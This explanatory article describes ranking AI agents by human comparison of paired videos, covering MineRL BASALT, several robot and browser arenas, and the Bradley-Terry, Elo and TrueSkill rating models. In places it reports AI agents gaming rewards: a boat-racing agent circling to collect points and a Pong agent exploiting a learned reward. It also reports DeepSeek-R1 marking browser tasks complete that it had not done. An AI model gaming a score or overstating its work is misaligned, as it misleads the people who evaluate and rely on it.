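# Ranking AI agents by human comparison of paired videos

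## What the method is and why it is used

Human comparison of paired videos is a way to evaluate AI agents on tasks that no program can score. People watch videos of two agents attempting the same task and say which did better, and a statistical model turns many of these judgments into a ranking. The best-documented case is MineRL BASALT, a competition held in 2021 and 2022 in which research teams built agents to play the video game Minecraft.

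One of the BASALT tasks in Minecraft is to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. Two agents from different teams start at the same spot in the mountains, each with two buckets of water and a snowball. The game has no camera, so an agent's picture is whatever it has in view when it throws the snowball. An agent that does well climbs to a good ledge, empties a bucket over the edge, walks away and turns round before it throws. The organisers record both attempts and show the two videos side by side to a person who has read the task description. That person completes the comparison by picking the left player, the right player or a draw.

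*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the 2022 competition, contains about 3,000 of these answers and the reasons people gave for them. One person complained that the player on the left could not even get up a mountainside. The player on the right had not finished the task either, but at least seemed able to find its way around. Both agents would have failed a pass-or-fail test, but a person comparing them could still tell them apart.

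The agent is the system being evaluated. In BASALT it is a game-playing program, and in other uses of the method it is a robot policy (the program that controls a robot) or a model that operates a computer. A recording is the video of one attempt by one agent at one task. The judge is the person who watches two recordings, and a comparison is one judge's answer about one pair, which can be left, right or draw. A draw means that neither recording is better. Minecraft generates each world from a number called the seed, so two agents with the same seed get the same start. An alternative to comparison is a scalar score, a number that a person or a program gives to one recording on its own, such as success or failure, a grade from 1 to 5, or progress from 0 to 100.

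The method is for open-ended tasks that are described in words, have many acceptable outcomes, and have no reliable automatic check of success. There is little reason to pay people to watch videos when a scalar score is easy to compute and measures what it appears to measure.

### Why a program cannot mark these tasks

In their competition proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) set out four tasks that they expected to be open-ended in this sense. It helps to try writing an automatic check for each.

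In the cave task, the agent starts on a plain and has to find a cave that the game generated. A program that only tested whether the agent was underground would also pass an agent that dug itself a hole. The organisers anticipated this at least for the human players who recorded demonstrations, whose instructions forbid digging down from the surface.

In the waterfall task, a program with access to the game's internals could detect poured water, but judging whether the picture is scenic, as it is supposed to be, is harder. In 2022 the team GoUp entered an agent that made waterfalls at nearly the rate of human players, but Milani and colleagues found that it struggled on all the judges' other criteria, including the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. A check for running water would have missed most of the difference between the agent and a human player.

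The animal pen task is the closest to a checklist. The agent must build a pen next to a house in a village and lure in two animals of the same kind, without harming the village. The instructions explain harm only by example: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. Players may reshape the ground near a house to make room for the pen, so a scoring program would have to tell this landscaping from damage.

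The last task is to build a village house that matches the style of its neighbours without harming the village. A fixed template will not work because village styles vary with the terrain. A measure of similarity to the existing houses would score an exact copy highest, but the organisers told their human players that they did not need copies and were more interested in slight deviations within the same style.

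A working check may still be possible. A determined programmer could improve on each check above, and Shah and colleagues claimed only that they expected the job to be hard. I would worry more about a check that merely looks good enough, because people will believe its results.

The usual example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward getting around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, knocking them over each time they came back, while it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players, without having to finish the race.

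People mostly cite this as a failure of training, because the reward function, the formula used to score an agent's behavior during training, reinforced the wrong behavior. It was also a failure of evaluation. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. A ranking based on that score would have placed the burning boat above the human players. A judge who watched it next to a boat that finished would be very unlikely to rank it higher.

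Judges may ignore what matters or give weight to what does not. Shah and colleagues foresaw this but did not think it a major problem for a competition, since everyone knows that the teams are trying to do well in the judges' eyes. They added that real applications would need to ensure that the judges' verdicts correlate with real-world value. Their reasoning is fair for a contest but less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a robot works well.

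### Where the method comes from

Psychologists were collecting judgements about pairs long before there were agents to judge. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supplied a theory for a practice that already existed; Thorndike, for one, had scaled samples of handwriting and children's drawings this way. Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Show someone the same two samples of handwriting on different days and they may prefer a different one each time. He used the inconsistency as a measuring instrument. If people prefer sample A to sample B almost always, the two are far apart in quality; if they split evenly, the two are level. In his simplest case, where impressions of every sample vary by the same amount, the distance is

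$$S_A - S_B = \sqrt{2}\,x_{AB}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, and $x_{AB}$ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgements that favour A. An even split gives $x_{AB} = 0$, so the two samples have the same position. A share of 84 percent gives $x_{AB} = 1$, which puts A about 1.4 units above B. One unit is the spread of people's impressions of a single sample.

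The zero of this scale is arbitrary. Thurstone picks one sample as the origin, so the numbers give only distances between samples. He also wrote that pooling the answers of many people is safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the samples. Both points matter for everything built on the scale since.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons of paired videos to train agents. Each clip was one to two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or declined to compare them. From these answers, a neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour, so that the clips people preferred had higher total rewards. The agent practised against this predicted reward, and people compared clips of its new behaviour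 to train the network further. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips. It learned this without a hand-written reward function, and it is unclear how to write one for a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But they used the comparisons only to train the agents. When a game or simulation had a known reward, they measured the trained agent by that reward. The backflip had no known reward, so they published the video and left viewers to form their own opinion.

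### Training on comparisons and evaluating with them

Human comparisons of paired videos can be used to train agents or to evaluate them. In both cases, a person watches two videos and picks one. In training, these choices are used to update the agent, which changes its later behavior. Evaluation compares finished agents, so the choices affect only what people believe about them.

Training a learned reward and ranking finished agents require different videos. A reward can be learned from judgments of clips about two seconds long, and the clips in the 2017 experiments generally began from different situations. A judge ranking finished agents needs to see the whole attempt, because two seconds of wall-building shows very little about the quality of a house. Both agents also need to start from the same place, or the judge may mistake lucky terrain for skill. Training carries its own risk that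 the agent will learn to exploit errors in the learned reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training on Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

Comparisons can be used to train an agent or to rank it, and the BASALT team NotYourRL encountered both uses in 2021. The team first tried to train on comparisons of short clips. Because it was short of time, it had a program label the clips by simple rules (human play beats the agent's play, later clips beat earlier ones). Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the resulting reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time in all four tasks but did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team dropped the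 model and submitted an agent trained purely by imitating human players, which human judges ranked third by comparing whole attempts.

In 2022, by contrast, KAIROS trained its agent partly on people's preferences between videos of the agent at work. The judges' comparisons placed it ninth of the eleven teams on the leaderboard in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), slightly below the organisers' baseline. Two teams provide little evidence on whether training on comparisons works in Minecraft, but they do show that an agent can rank well in human comparisons without being trained on them, and can rank poorly despite such training.

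### How BASALT used it

BASALT was meant to encourage research on learning from human feedback, which covers any technique that uses demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or other feedback to teach an agent what people want, instead of a hand-written reward function. Researchers usually tested such techniques on games with a known score, which they hid from the agent. Shah and colleagues objected that the design of these games often reveals the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play as intended gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity tend to score highly without ever receiving a reward. In one simulated walking task, an agent that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of expert performance, because staying alive is a large part of the task. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent placed in a village gets no indication from the game that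 it should build a house there.

The organisers supplied no reward function. Teams received an English description of each task, the Minecraft environment and recordings of people doing the task. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, gave competitors and judges the same description. Teams could use any technique except extracting information from the game's internals beyond what the environment provided, which was banned because the real world offers no such access. The organisers also capped computing time and human feedback during training so that they could retrain the leading entries and check that the retrained agents behaved like the submitted ones. They then ran each agent on new seeds, and paid judges compared the recordings. A rating system turned the comparisons into scores, which alone decided the three main prizes.

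Judging agents by results in this way kept the rules short. Any way of solving the task counted as progress, and Shah and colleagues recall barely any requests to clarify the rules, unlike in other competitions. But judges could reward only what they saw on the screen. KAIROS won in 2021 with an earlier entry that combined a navigation program learned from human play with hand-written routines, and switched between them using a classifier trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images. GoUp won in 2022 with a similar mixture of scripts and learned parts. This openness is useful for finding out which agent does the task best, but it is a weaker way to steer research towards the techniques the organisers cared about. In both years they set aside separate prizes for research that interested them.

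The 2021 organisers also gave a prize for the most human-like agent. They used the same procedure but asked judges which of two agents behaved more like a person, regardless of which did the task better. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what people are to compare. Changing the question changes what the ranking measures, even if the rest of the procedure stays the same.

Most of the recent use is in robotics. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues gathered more than 8,500 preferences between videos of simulated robots for *RobotArena ∞* (2025). In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators run two unnamed policies on a real robot themselves and compare them. People also compared paired videos from nine coding-agent systems for *Video2World* (2026). *R2S-Eval* (2026) treats human viewing as the natural reference but, to save effort, has a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text)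 watch the videos instead.

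## Recording the attempts and questioning the judges

Judges compare recordings of the agents, and a careless recording can spoil a comparison without the judge noticing. The BASALT organisers described their procedure in enough detail to go through it step by step.

### Making the recordings

The organisers ran every agent on held-out seeds, which they kept back for testing. Shah and colleagues planned to generate the test worlds in the same way as the training worlds, changing only the seed. If the seeds had been reused, a team could have done well by having its agent memorise a map. An agent that remembered where the nearest cave was would walk straight to it and appear very good at exploring on video.

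Some seeds are unusable for the animal pen task because they start it in a snowy area where no animals live, so Milani and colleagues promised the 2022 teams villages with suitable animals nearby. In BEDD, they then published eleven test seeds for each task, along with the recordings of the 2022 agents. A researcher can record a new agent in the same worlds and ask judges to compare it with the old recordings, without rerunning the whole competition. But because the seeds are now public, the comparison is fair only if researchers don't train in those worlds, and judges can't tell from the videos whether they did.

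Both recordings in a pair come from the same seed because the starting terrain can greatly affect what happens. In the demonstrations that people recorded for the competition, players took a minute on average to find a cave, but one found a cave and ended the game in under three seconds, and another fell into a ravine and died in under five. The difference between those two recordings is mostly due to the terrain.

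Giving both players the same start removes this luck from each comparison but not from the ranking. In 2022 the organisers recorded attempts on ten seeds per task. The dataset covers 17 players: agents from 13 teams, a baseline, a random agent and two people. If all of them attempted every task on every seed, there were 680 recordings, and the 3,049 comparisons amount to about nine viewings of each. More judges would have given a steadier opinion of the same ten attempts, but only more seeds would have shown whether an agent that did well on those ten could also do well on others.

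The organisers also limited the length of each attempt.

| Task | Time limit | Average human demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3 min | 1 min |
| Make a waterfall | 5 min | 1 min 24 s |
| Build an animal pen | 5 min | 1 min 59 s |
| Build a village house | 12 min | 6 min 31 s |

Agents had roughly two to three and a half times as long as people took. Without a time limit, an agent wandering at random might eventually reach a cave, and the judge would have to watch it wander. The limit disadvantages slow agents, since a judge sees a house without a roof even if the agent would have added one in the thirteenth minute.

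An agent could end its attempt early, and the cave task required it to recognise when it was inside a cave and stop. Human players did not always do this. In 67 of the cave demonstrations, apparently all by the same player, the player found a cave, explored it, then left to look for others.

Judges see the game from the agent's point of view, so they see only what the agent looks at. An agent that builds close to the wall may never turn the camera on the roof. In the description of the house task, the organisers therefore require the player to turn around slowly once the house is ready, so that all the walls and the roof come into view. Damage to the village is harder to catch. A judge will see an agent smash a farm, but not the animals that escape through a gate the agent left open behind it.

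The judges saw the two agents labelled only as "Left Player" and "Right Player", above file names made of random characters. This keeps judges from favouring a team with a reputation, or from recognising an earlier winner by name and voting for it again, but it does not hide how an agent moves. The judges knew that some players might be programs, because they had to say which of the two seemed more human-like. One judge complained of a player who "did nothing and still behaved like a bot".

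### Players of known quality

Shah and colleagues noted after the 2021 competition that scores were hard to compare from one year to the next, because paired comparisons rank agents only relative to each other. The only fixed reference on the 2021 leaderboard was a simple imitation-learning agent that the organisers had given every team as a baseline. A team could see that it had beaten the baseline, but not how far it was from playing like a person.

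In 2022 the organisers added two human players, who attempted the same tasks on the same ten seeds, and an agent that chose its actions at random. Averaged over the four tasks, the human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, the winning agent GoUp 0.73, the second team 0.13, the baseline −0.32 and the random agent −1.35. GoUp was thus about three-fifths of the way from random play to the weaker human player. Without these extra players, readers of the leaderboard could have seen that GoUp was well ahead of the second team, but not how much room it had to improve.

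The two people set a high upper reference. Milani and colleagues describe them as experts and disclose that both were dataset authors, so they would have known the tasks, and what the judges would look for, better than any ordinary player. An agent that performed slightly worse than them might still build a better house than most Minecraft players.

The random agent also helps check the judges. Milani and colleagues suggest looking at its results on every detailed question that judges answer. It should do badly on all of them except the ones about harming the village, since an agent that gets almost nothing done will rarely damage anything. If it did well on choosing a location or matching the local style, something would be wrong with the question or the judges.

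### Finding the judges

In 2021 the organisers, Shah and colleagues, first tried to get comparisons for free by planning a public leaderboard on which the teams would judge one another. From its second submission onwards, each team would have to compare other teams' agents, which the organisers estimated would take one or two hours per submission. They also meant to invite outside Minecraft players, and they gave five prizes by lottery to people who had helped. The public leaderboard never had enough comparisons for a reliable ranking, and the final leaderboard put the teams in a completely different order. Competitors are also awkward judges because they have an interest in the result.

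The organisers hired contractors to make the comparisons for the final ranking. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for supplying thousands of comparisons, so each must have made hundreds on average. The organisers planned for contractors to read the task description and look at examples of better and worse attempts before they started. People get practised at judging after hundreds of pairs, but with only eight judges, one person's preferences, such as what makes a good waterfall, can change a team's rank.

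The organisers changed both arrangements in 2022. Under AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules*, an organiser would watch one recording of an agent in each task and grade it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant as good as the random agent, 2 as good as the baseline and 5 as good as a person. This score was only for the public leaderboard during the competition and would not count towards the final result. Human comparisons came after the deadline. The rules provided for a first round with up to 50 teams and a longer second round for the best 20, which would continue until their order settled.

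Milani and colleagues recruited the judges for these comparisons mainly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Workers had to have completed at least 10,000 jobs on the site, with at least 99 percent of their work accepted. Such a record is good evidence that someone follows instructions, but it doesn't show whether they have ever played Minecraft, so the organisers added a quiz.

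The quiz had eight questions on the basics of the game, such as what a bed is for, which creatures can hurt the player and what happens when you jump into water. Each question had a set of boxes to tick, and a worker passed by getting at least 65 percent of all the boxes right, including those that should be left empty. Random guessing would get about half of them right. The quiz could therefore keep out most people who had never seen the game, but it didn't test the judgement needed to decide, for example, whether a house suits its village.

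The organisers kept answers from 65 workers. About ten of them gave more than 100 answers each, which together make up at least a third of the dataset. The most active worker gave about 10 percent of all answers. Milani and colleagues consider this a healthy spread, and it is broader than in 2021. The organisers did not ask for the workers' age, country or anything else about them, so nobody can check whether different groups of judges wanted different things from a village house.

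### Catching careless answers

Despite the entry conditions, the organisers removed 417 answers for low quality, about 12 percent of the total, and kept 3,049. They could do this because every judge had to explain their overall choice in at least 100 characters.

A vote alone does not show whether the judge watched the videos. Somebody who clicks "Left Player" on every page leaves a record that looks like real opinions and is right fairly often. A written reason is harder to fake quickly. Milani and colleagues checked the reasons by hand and found some that workers had reused and others that were unrelated to the videos. They report that the reasons helped substantially with this check, and they recommend that future competitions ask for them.

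The organisers dropped answers that gave repeated or irrelevant reasons, whichever player the vote was for. If they had instead removed votes for players that seemed worse to them, the ranking would have drifted towards their own opinion.

This check has probably become weaker. The organisers collected their answers between November 2022 and January 2023, when few people used chatbots to write. A worker can now have a chatbot write a plausible sentence about a waterfall without watching the videos. Anyone repeating the exercise would do well to record how long each judge spent on the videos, or to ask about something that only a viewer would know.

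Draws became much less common after the change of judges. Milani and colleagues report that 80 percent of the answers in 2021 were draws. In 2022 the share was 28 percent for caves, 31 percent for waterfalls and 44 percent for both pens and houses. They take the drop as support for their set-up, but acknowledge that it may come from the move to Mechanical Turk. Better agents may also have contributed, since two agents that fail in the same way are hard to tell apart. Adding the reference players was another cause, because the 2022 figures include pairs with an expert human or the random agent, which judges should seldom need to call a draw. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the new judges paid more attention.

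### The waterfall form

A worker who accepted the job saw a page for one of the four tasks, which the site picked at random. The site also picked the pair of agents whose comparison would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking. The top of the page had instructions, the task description and a link to example videos with explanations of why they were good. The two recordings appeared side by side below.

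For the waterfall task, the judge first answered two factual questions about each player separately: whether the player had made a waterfall, and whether the player had one in view when the video ended, not counting natural waterfalls. Both players could get a yes.

Four comparative questions followed:

- Which player moved more efficiently?
- Which player chose a better location for the waterfall?
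- Which player took a better picture of it?
- Which player seemed more human-like, rather than a bot?

The judge could answer each question with the left player, the right player, a draw or "not applicable". The judge then saw a question about which player was better overall, with only left, right and draw as options, followed by the box for the reason.

A judge could prefer one player to the other without finding any difference between them on the waterfall itself. If neither player had made a waterfall in the earlier pair, where the player on the left could not get up the mountainside, the judge would answer no to both factual questions for both players. The instructions said to choose a draw for location if neither player had made a waterfall, and a draw for the picture if neither had photographed one. The player on the right would still win on movement and probably overall.

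A draw on this form can mean that both players took good photographs of equal merit or that neither took a photograph. The answers to the factual questions can distinguish these cases afterwards, but only on points the organisers thought to ask about.

The other forms followed the same plan with different questions. The pen form had six factual questions, including whether the pen had a gate and whether it held at least two animals of the same kind. The house form had one factual question, about harm to the village, and seven comparative questions on subjects such as the choice of blocks and the match with local style. The dataset holds 27,905 comparisons, counting every answer to a comparative question.

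Shah and colleagues originally wanted the detailed questions so that teams with low scores would get an explanation. In 2022 the judges' instructions added that the questions "may help you decide" which player did better. Going through the same points before choosing should make judges more consistent, but it also steers them. A judge who has just answered seven questions about a house, several of them on looks, may weigh looks more heavily than someone who had only read the task description. Judges could also give more weight to human-likeness, which was not part of the task but was the last thing they considered before the overall choice.

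The judges' form for the waterfall task described the player taking the picture by throwing a snowball, as in 2021. But Milani and colleagues had told the 2022 teams to take it by pressing the Escape key, which also ended the attempt, and their list of starting items contains no snowball. It looks as if someone carried the old wording over. This probably did little harm, because one of the factual questions was about what the player was looking at when the video ended, which works for either version. Still, a judge who took the description literally could have seen no snowball and concluded that neither player had taken a picture.

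The written reasons averaged around 200 characters, longer than required. Some record how a judge weighed one thing against another, which the tick boxes cannot. One judge preferred the player on the right because it had built a house, but noted that it had used the wrong type of block. For that judge, finishing the house mattered more than matching the village. Another judge, comparing two players looking for a cave, picked the one that had explored more new places, while the other had stopped moving.

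### When the judge watches something other than a game

The method transfers most easily from Minecraft to simulated robots. The judges in *RobotArena ∞* watch videos, as the BASALT judges did, and a simulator can return the robot and objects to exactly the same positions for each policy, much as a seed recreates the same game world.

In *RoboArena*, the judge is in the room with the robot and can look at a grasp from the side or hear a cup hit the table, while someone watching a video has only what the camera caught. But a real scene can't be reset from a seed, so somebody has to put the objects back by hand before the second policy's turn, and the start is never quite the same. Without a recording, nobody else can look at the same two attempts and give a second opinion.

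Agents that operate a web browser raise a different problem, because they can talk to the judge. For *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited people in five English-speaking countries through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked them for tasks that required clicking around on websites, such as comparing fares for a bus from Boston to New York. The researchers then picked two of five language models at random and gave each the same task, the same software for controlling a browser and its own browser.

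When both agents had finished, participants saw their written answers, an animated image of each agent's steps in the browser, and a log in which each agent had noted its goal for every step. Participants marked each step as correct or incorrect and explained what was wrong with the incorrect ones. Finally they voted for the left agent, the right agent or a tie.

The marks for single steps serve a similar purpose to BASALT's detailed questions. However, the BASALT organisers wrote those questions, whereas here the participant judged each step by the goal the agent had set. An agent with modest goals could therefore have many steps marked correct without getting far with the task.

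Anupam and colleagues approved 213 responses but were left with 109, from 98 people, after losing the rest to system outages, logging problems and invalid answers. The five models form ten possible pairs, so each pair was compared about eleven times on average. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, which surprised them because it was the only model that could not process screenshots and had to rely on the page's text.

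This may be chance, since there were so few comparisons. R1's answers may also have persuaded participants that it had done better than it had. In a separate test, Anupam and colleagues gave the models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page, and used another model to review the logs. R1 never detected the banner, yet it marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. Participants who read a confident answer may not check it against the animation. It is unknown whether this influenced any of the 109 votes. The BASALT judges saw only what the agents did, so an agent's description of its own work could not have influenced them.

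In *BrowserArena*, the person judging is also the person who wanted the task done. This is an advantage over BASALT, where judges had to work out from a paragraph what someone else would count as a good waterfall. To see whether other people would agree with the original participants, Anupam and colleagues showed 25 of the pairs to new judges and collected 165 further votes. The majority of the new judges gave the same answer as the original participant 63 percent of the time. When ties were left out, agreement rose to 100 percent. The new judges seem to have largely agreed with the participants about which agent was better, but differed on how large a difference had to be before they would pick a side instead of calling a tie.

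*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a similar arena for agents that operate a whole desktop. Kovuru and Jannu work for the company that makes the arena. Their preprint presents a design but no results, and all its numbers are worked examples or come from simulations. It is worth reading for its rules, because many of them guard against faults that could affect any of the arenas above.

A user submits a task, and two systems attempt it at the same time on separate fresh virtual machines, with the same instruction, files, tools, step limit and time limit. This controls for most of what a shared seed controls for in Minecraft, although a live website may still show the two machines different content. New tasks replace held-out seeds. A system cannot have trained on a request written a minute ago, but it may have trained on a similar older one, so the design filters out near-duplicates.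 Unlike BASALT, where every agent faced the same worlds, the arena has no common test. Only the two systems in a pair share a task, so one system may happen to draw easier tasks than another.

The judge sees the task, a replay of each run and the final results, and learns the systems' names only after voting. Kovuru and Jannu let the judge pick a winner, declare a tie, declare both results unacceptable, or abstain and give a reason. They would discard a comparison if text on the judge's screen revealed a model's name, if an outage kept one system from producing anything, or if the two systems had different step limits. They would also discard votes cast faster than a person could read both results. That last rule would have been useful in BASALT, where judges spent an average of about six minutes on each house comparison, including the form, even though a single recording could last twelve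 minutes.

*CoArena* also limits the influence of the user who submitted the task. The user may judge the two attempts without seeing the systems' names, but the user's vote stops counting once an independent judge has voted. This presumably makes it harder to manipulate the leaderboard by submitting tasks and voting on them. But it fits poorly with the paper's own argument for the arena, that whether a result is acceptable often depends on who asked for it. If the user wanted a short summary and a stranger prefers the long one, *CoArena* would credit the system that wrote the long one, while *BrowserArena* would credit the system that wrote the short one.

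Neither design includes a human attempt or a random agent, so the top-ranked system could still fail at most of what people ask of it. Judges in *CoArena* could report this by marking both results as unacceptable. Kovuru and Jannu record these votes separately but count them as ties in the rating. Anupam and colleagues did not accept such votes, because they wanted to know which agent had got further even when both had failed.

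## Turning comparisons into a ranking

The judges answer each comparison with left, right or draw. The simplest way to rank the agents is by the share of their comparisons that they won. This is fair if every agent faced every other agent equally often. Otherwise, an agent can rank higher just by facing weaker opponents.

Here are 100 invented comparisons among three agents, without draws. The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model, explained below.

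| Pair | Comparisons | Judges' answers | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | A 13, B 7 | A 12, B 8 |
| A and C | 10 | A 8, C 2 | A 9, C 1 |
| B and C | 70 | B 61, C 9 | B 60, C 10 |

Agent B won 68 of its 90 comparisons (76 percent) and agent A won 21 of its 30 (70 percent), so B comes first by win rate. But the judges preferred A in 13 of the 20 comparisons between the two. B has the higher win rate because most of its comparisons were against agent C, which is easy to beat.

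### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 that takes the opponents into account. Each agent has a strength $\theta$, and the chance that one agent beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = g(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two equal agents each win half the time. An agent that is 1 unit stronger wins 73 percent of the time, and one that is 2 units stronger wins 88 percent. Thurstone's scale is similar but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

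Jangir and colleagues, who ranked simulated robots this way, write the model in an equivalent form that is easier to use by hand. If $\lambda = e^{\theta}$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the judges' actual answers most probable. At the best fit, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each agent as the agent really had. For the invented data, $\lambda_A = 9$, $\lambda_B = 6$ and $\lambda_C = 1$ meet this condition:

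- A: $20 \times \frac{9}{15} + 10 \times \frac{9}{10} = 12 + 9 = 21$ wins
- B: $20 \times \frac{6}{15} + 70 \times \frac{6}{7} = 8 + 60 = 68$ wins
- C: $10 \times \frac{1}{10} + 70 \times \frac{1}{7} = 1 + 10 = 11$ wins

A now comes first, with a 60 percent chance of beating B. In practice, a computer finds the strengths by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. It can't get stuck on a wrong answer, because the likelihood has only one peak when written in terms of $\theta$. But the search never settles on a strength for an agent that won every comparison, because a higher strength always fits that record slightly better. *RoboArena* mentions the usual remedy, a small penalty on extreme strengths.

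After these 100 comparisons, the order of the top two agents is still uncertain. The gap between A and B is $\ln(9/6) = 0.41$, with a standard error of about 0.42. The 95 percent confidence interval for A's chance of beating B runs from 40 to 77 percent. The judges mostly compared B with C, whose order was never in doubt. Jangir and colleagues publish intervals of this kind with their ranking, using a version of the calculation that tolerates some error in the model.

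### Elo

Elo, the rating system used in chess, relies on the same formula but changes the ratings after each comparison instead of fitting them all at once. In the notation of *RoboArena*, which tried Elo on its robot data, the update is

$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + K\,\big(y - g(\theta_A - \theta_B)\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if A wins, 0 if A loses and 0.5 for a draw, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the example, A has a 60 percent chance of winning. If $K$ is 0.1, A's rating rises by 0.04 after a win and falls by 0.06 after a loss. After a draw it falls by 0.01, because a draw counts as 0.5, slightly less than the predicted 0.6.

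The order of the comparisons affects the ratings. If agents A and B both start at 0 with $K = 0.5$ and A wins the first comparison, A rises to 0.25 and B falls to −0.25. If B wins the second, the ratings move further because the win is an upset, and B ends at 0.06 with A at −0.06. If B had won first and A second, A would be ahead. In chess, it makes sense for recent games to count for more because a player's strength changes over the years. But BASALT's agents were finished before anyone judged them, and the order in which judges watched their videos was arbitrary. A Bradley-Terry fit weights all the comparisons equally, regardless of order.

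### TrueSkill

BASALT used TrueSkill, which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006. For each agent, TrueSkill stores a best estimate of its strength (the mean) and the uncertainty of that estimate (the standard deviation). Milani and colleagues prefer it to Elo because it provides an uncertainty for each rating and can process comparisons of more than two agents at once. Only the first advantage mattered for BASALT, because its judges compared just two videos at a time.

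A TrueSkill update has four parts.

Before any comparison, every agent has the same prior, with the usual defaults of a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, or about 8.3. The large uncertainty means a new agent could plausibly be very good or very bad.

**Performance noise.** An agent's performance varies from one comparison to the next. The model represents it as the agent's strength plus a random amount with standard deviation $\beta$, usually 25/6 (about 4.2), and assumes that the judge prefers the better performance.

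**Draw margin.** The model predicts a draw if the two performances differ by less than a set margin. The worked example below sets the margin to zero.

**Update.** After a win, the winner's mean goes up, the loser's goes down, and both uncertainties shrink. Write $\mu$ for a mean and $\sigma$ for an uncertainty, with $W$ for the winner and $L$ for the loser. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was:

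$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_L^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_W - \mu_L}{c}, \qquad v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w = v(v+t)$$

$$\mu_W \leftarrow \mu_W + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_L \leftarrow \mu_L - \frac{\sigma_L^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,w\right)$$

$\phi(t)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $t$, and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $t$. If the favourite wins, $t$ is positive and $v$ is small, so the ratings change little. If the favourite loses, $t$ is negative and $v$ is large, so they change more.

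Now let one new agent beat another. Their means are equal, so $t = 0$, $v = 0.399/0.5 = 0.798$ and $w = 0.798^2 = 0.637$. The rest is arithmetic:

- $\sigma^2 = (25/3)^2 = 69.44$ and $\beta^2 = (25/6)^2 = 17.36$
- $c^2 = 2 \times 17.36 + 2 \times 69.44 = 173.61$, so $c = 13.18$
- Change in each mean: $\frac{69.44}{13.18} \times 0.798 = 4.2$
- New means: 29.2 for the winner and 20.8 for the loser
- New uncertainty for both: $\sqrt{69.44 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 0.637)} = \sqrt{51.8} = 7.2$

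The 0.4 in the last line is $\sigma^2/c^2$. One comparison has moved the agents' ratings more than 8 points apart, but each rating has an uncertainty of 7.2, so their order could easily be wrong.

The full system also adds a little uncertainty before each comparison, so that ratings can keep changing as players improve. The example leaves this out, and it is unnecessary in a competition between agents that no longer change.

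The uncertainty also determines how much each agent's rating changes. In Elo, both ratings change by the same amount. In TrueSkill, suppose a new agent beats an established agent whose rating has a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 0.7. The new agent gains 5.4 points, but the established agent loses only 0.04, because one surprising result is weak evidence against a long record.

An uncertainty of 0.7 is realistic, since Shah and colleagues report it as typical for an agent on one task at the end of the 2021 competition. With the usual settings and no draws, an agent needs roughly 120 closely matched comparisons to reduce its uncertainty from 8.3 to 0.7. Ten teams and a baseline on four tasks would therefore need about 2,600 comparisons, which agrees with the organisers' statement that they needed thousands.

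### What a draw does

The models handle draws in several ways, and the choice can change how far apart two agents appear.

Jangir and colleagues let judges call a draw but exclude draws when fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose judges compare agents A and B 100 times, with 80 draws, 15 wins for A and 5 for B. Without the draws, A won 15 out of 20, so the model gives A a 75 percent chance of beating B. Another common approach counts a draw as half a win for each side. A then has 55 wins out of 100, which lowers its chance to 55 percent.

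The 75 percent describes how often A wins when a judge sees a difference, and the 55 percent also reflects how rarely judges see one. Somebody choosing a robot would want to know that the choice makes no visible difference in four cases out of five. Leaving out the draws hides this, so anyone who does so should publish the number of draws next to the ranking.

Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1970 to predict draws as well as wins. In his model, draws are most likely between agents of equal strength, and one additional parameter sets how common they are overall. Frequent draws between two agents are therefore evidence that they are close in strength.

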